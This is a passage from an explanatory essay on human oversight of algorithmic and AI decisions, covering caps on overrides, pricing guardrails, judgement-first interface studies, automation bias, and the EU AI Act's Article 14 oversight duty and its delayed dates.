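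The study doesn't show that a cap improves decisions. No one gave these caseworkers a fixed number of overrides, and some of the apparent overrides may only reflect the tree's mistakes. In the model, the caseworker knows the gain exactly, so allowing more overrides can never do harm.

The case for a cap on overrides is stronger when people overrule a machine too often. The officer whose 300 overrides were right only 70 times lowered the number of correct decisions from 900 to 740. If the bank allowed this officer only 50 overrides, and the officer picked them no better than before, about 12 would be right and the total would be about 873. The cap would prevent most of the damage, but the bank would still do better with no overrides. To do better than the machine alone under a cap, the officer must be able to tell which overrides are most likely to be right.

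A cap on overrides can also be unfair. Under the best rule for using them, a household might miss out on a place early in the year that an identical household would get in the final week, when the caseworker has no reason to save an override.

### Setting guardrails in advance

A person can also set limits on the machine's decisions before it makes them. Chen, Hu and Li study a simple guardrail:

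*final decision = the smaller of the machine's recommendation and the person's cap*

In their example, pricing software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager sets a cap of $5.00 and charges that. The manager follows any recommendation below the cap.

A fixed guardrail, such as a cap, usually brings no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best decision as it collects more data. A cap set above the best decision eventually has no effect, and a cap set below it forces the algorithm to make a worse one.

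Even when an algorithm has plenty of data, guardrails can help if it ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from faulty records. Suppose a shop sold 100 units in each of the last ten weeks, but someone entered one week's sales as 1,000. A program that averages the records would forecast 190. A manager who knows that the shop never sells more than 130 can cap the forecast there, which limits the damage even if nobody finds the faulty record.

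The same cap would cause a shortage if a festival raised demand to 180. Who sets the cap also matters, because a stockroom manager whose bonus depends on low surplus has a reason to set it too low. The guardrail would then apply that manager's local goal to every order. Chen, Hu and Li's results are theoretical, so they show when a guardrail can help but not how well managers choose one.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

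People might rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

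Together, these three designs reduced the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice from 64% to 48%. When the advice was wrong, 27% of people using these designs found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw the advice immediately. But people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. Over all the questions, the designs made no significant difference to performance, and people rated the system as more complex. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy thinking hard.

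Answering first can also make people ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with specialists reading animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings immediately, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first.

| | AI shown at once | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
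| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

*Findings on which radiologists were least likely to disagree.

The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so the second group had good reason to reconsider. Yet they changed only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's, and they rated its advice as less useful. The extra step added no time on average, possibly because they spent so little time on the advice.

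Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better.

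Committing first added an average of 57 seconds to a case of about ten and a half minutes, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the procedure. About 95% of the doctors in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work.

The AI's opinion may not have been independent either. The doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's analysis, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should give the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

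Advice still influences people who make their own judgement first, especially under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the final estimate was about 4.1 points higher without time pressure and 4.8 points higher with it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

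Asking people for their judgement first therefore makes most sense when they are at least as good as the machine, or when the organisation needs an independent opinion. When the machine is much better, asking first may lead people to keep their wrong judgements as well as their correct ones.

### The legal duty of human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

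When a system identifies people from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. Separate checks may work better than shared monitoring, which brought no clear benefit in Skitka's simulator.

#### When the rule applies

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The delay began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act. The final amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets two new dates:

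- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the new dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems on the market before the new dates generally do not have to meet the requirements until their design changes significantly.

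#### Who has to prevent automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on the system's provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and working conditions. The provider might add a warning to the manual while the organisation gives each reviewer too many cases to check.

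A separate rule, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include helping overseers recognise automation bias, as far as the organisation controls its causes, though Article 26 doesn't state this directly.

The duty is also hard to enforce. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, and people may disagree about which decision was right. Suppose a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum in a provider's fairness test. An employer might still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's test.

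Providers could also respond by encouraging people to override the system too often. This would help a provider show that people don't simply follow its system, but the extra errors would harm the organisation using it and the people affected. The provider's choice would be locally rational if it made the combined decisions worse.

#### Green's criticism and the case for oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. A government might then use a faulty algorithm because a person is nominally in charge of it. Green would require agencies to first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

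The evidence on automation bias supports much of this criticism. But the Allegheny call workers noticed faulty scores and had the information and authority to act on them. A legal right to override an algorithm protects workers' authority to do this, even if it can't give them the necessary skill.

Oversight may have purposes other than accuracy. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, says that supporters of oversight also want to preserve human agency and make clear who is responsible, although he finds these benefits hard to demonstrate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may reflect a choice to accept some human errors so that people keep making the decisions. If so, lower accuracy wouldn't settle whether the rule is worthwhile, but its supporters should still say how many extra errors they would accept.

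Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. Article 14 goes further by requiring systems that people can oversee effectively, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should mean measures that actually reduce automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends requiring people to show that they can override the system and to practise regularly without it. An organisation could test its reviewers' ability to override the system by planting known errors among ordinary cases and recording how many they catch and how many correct decisions they reverse.
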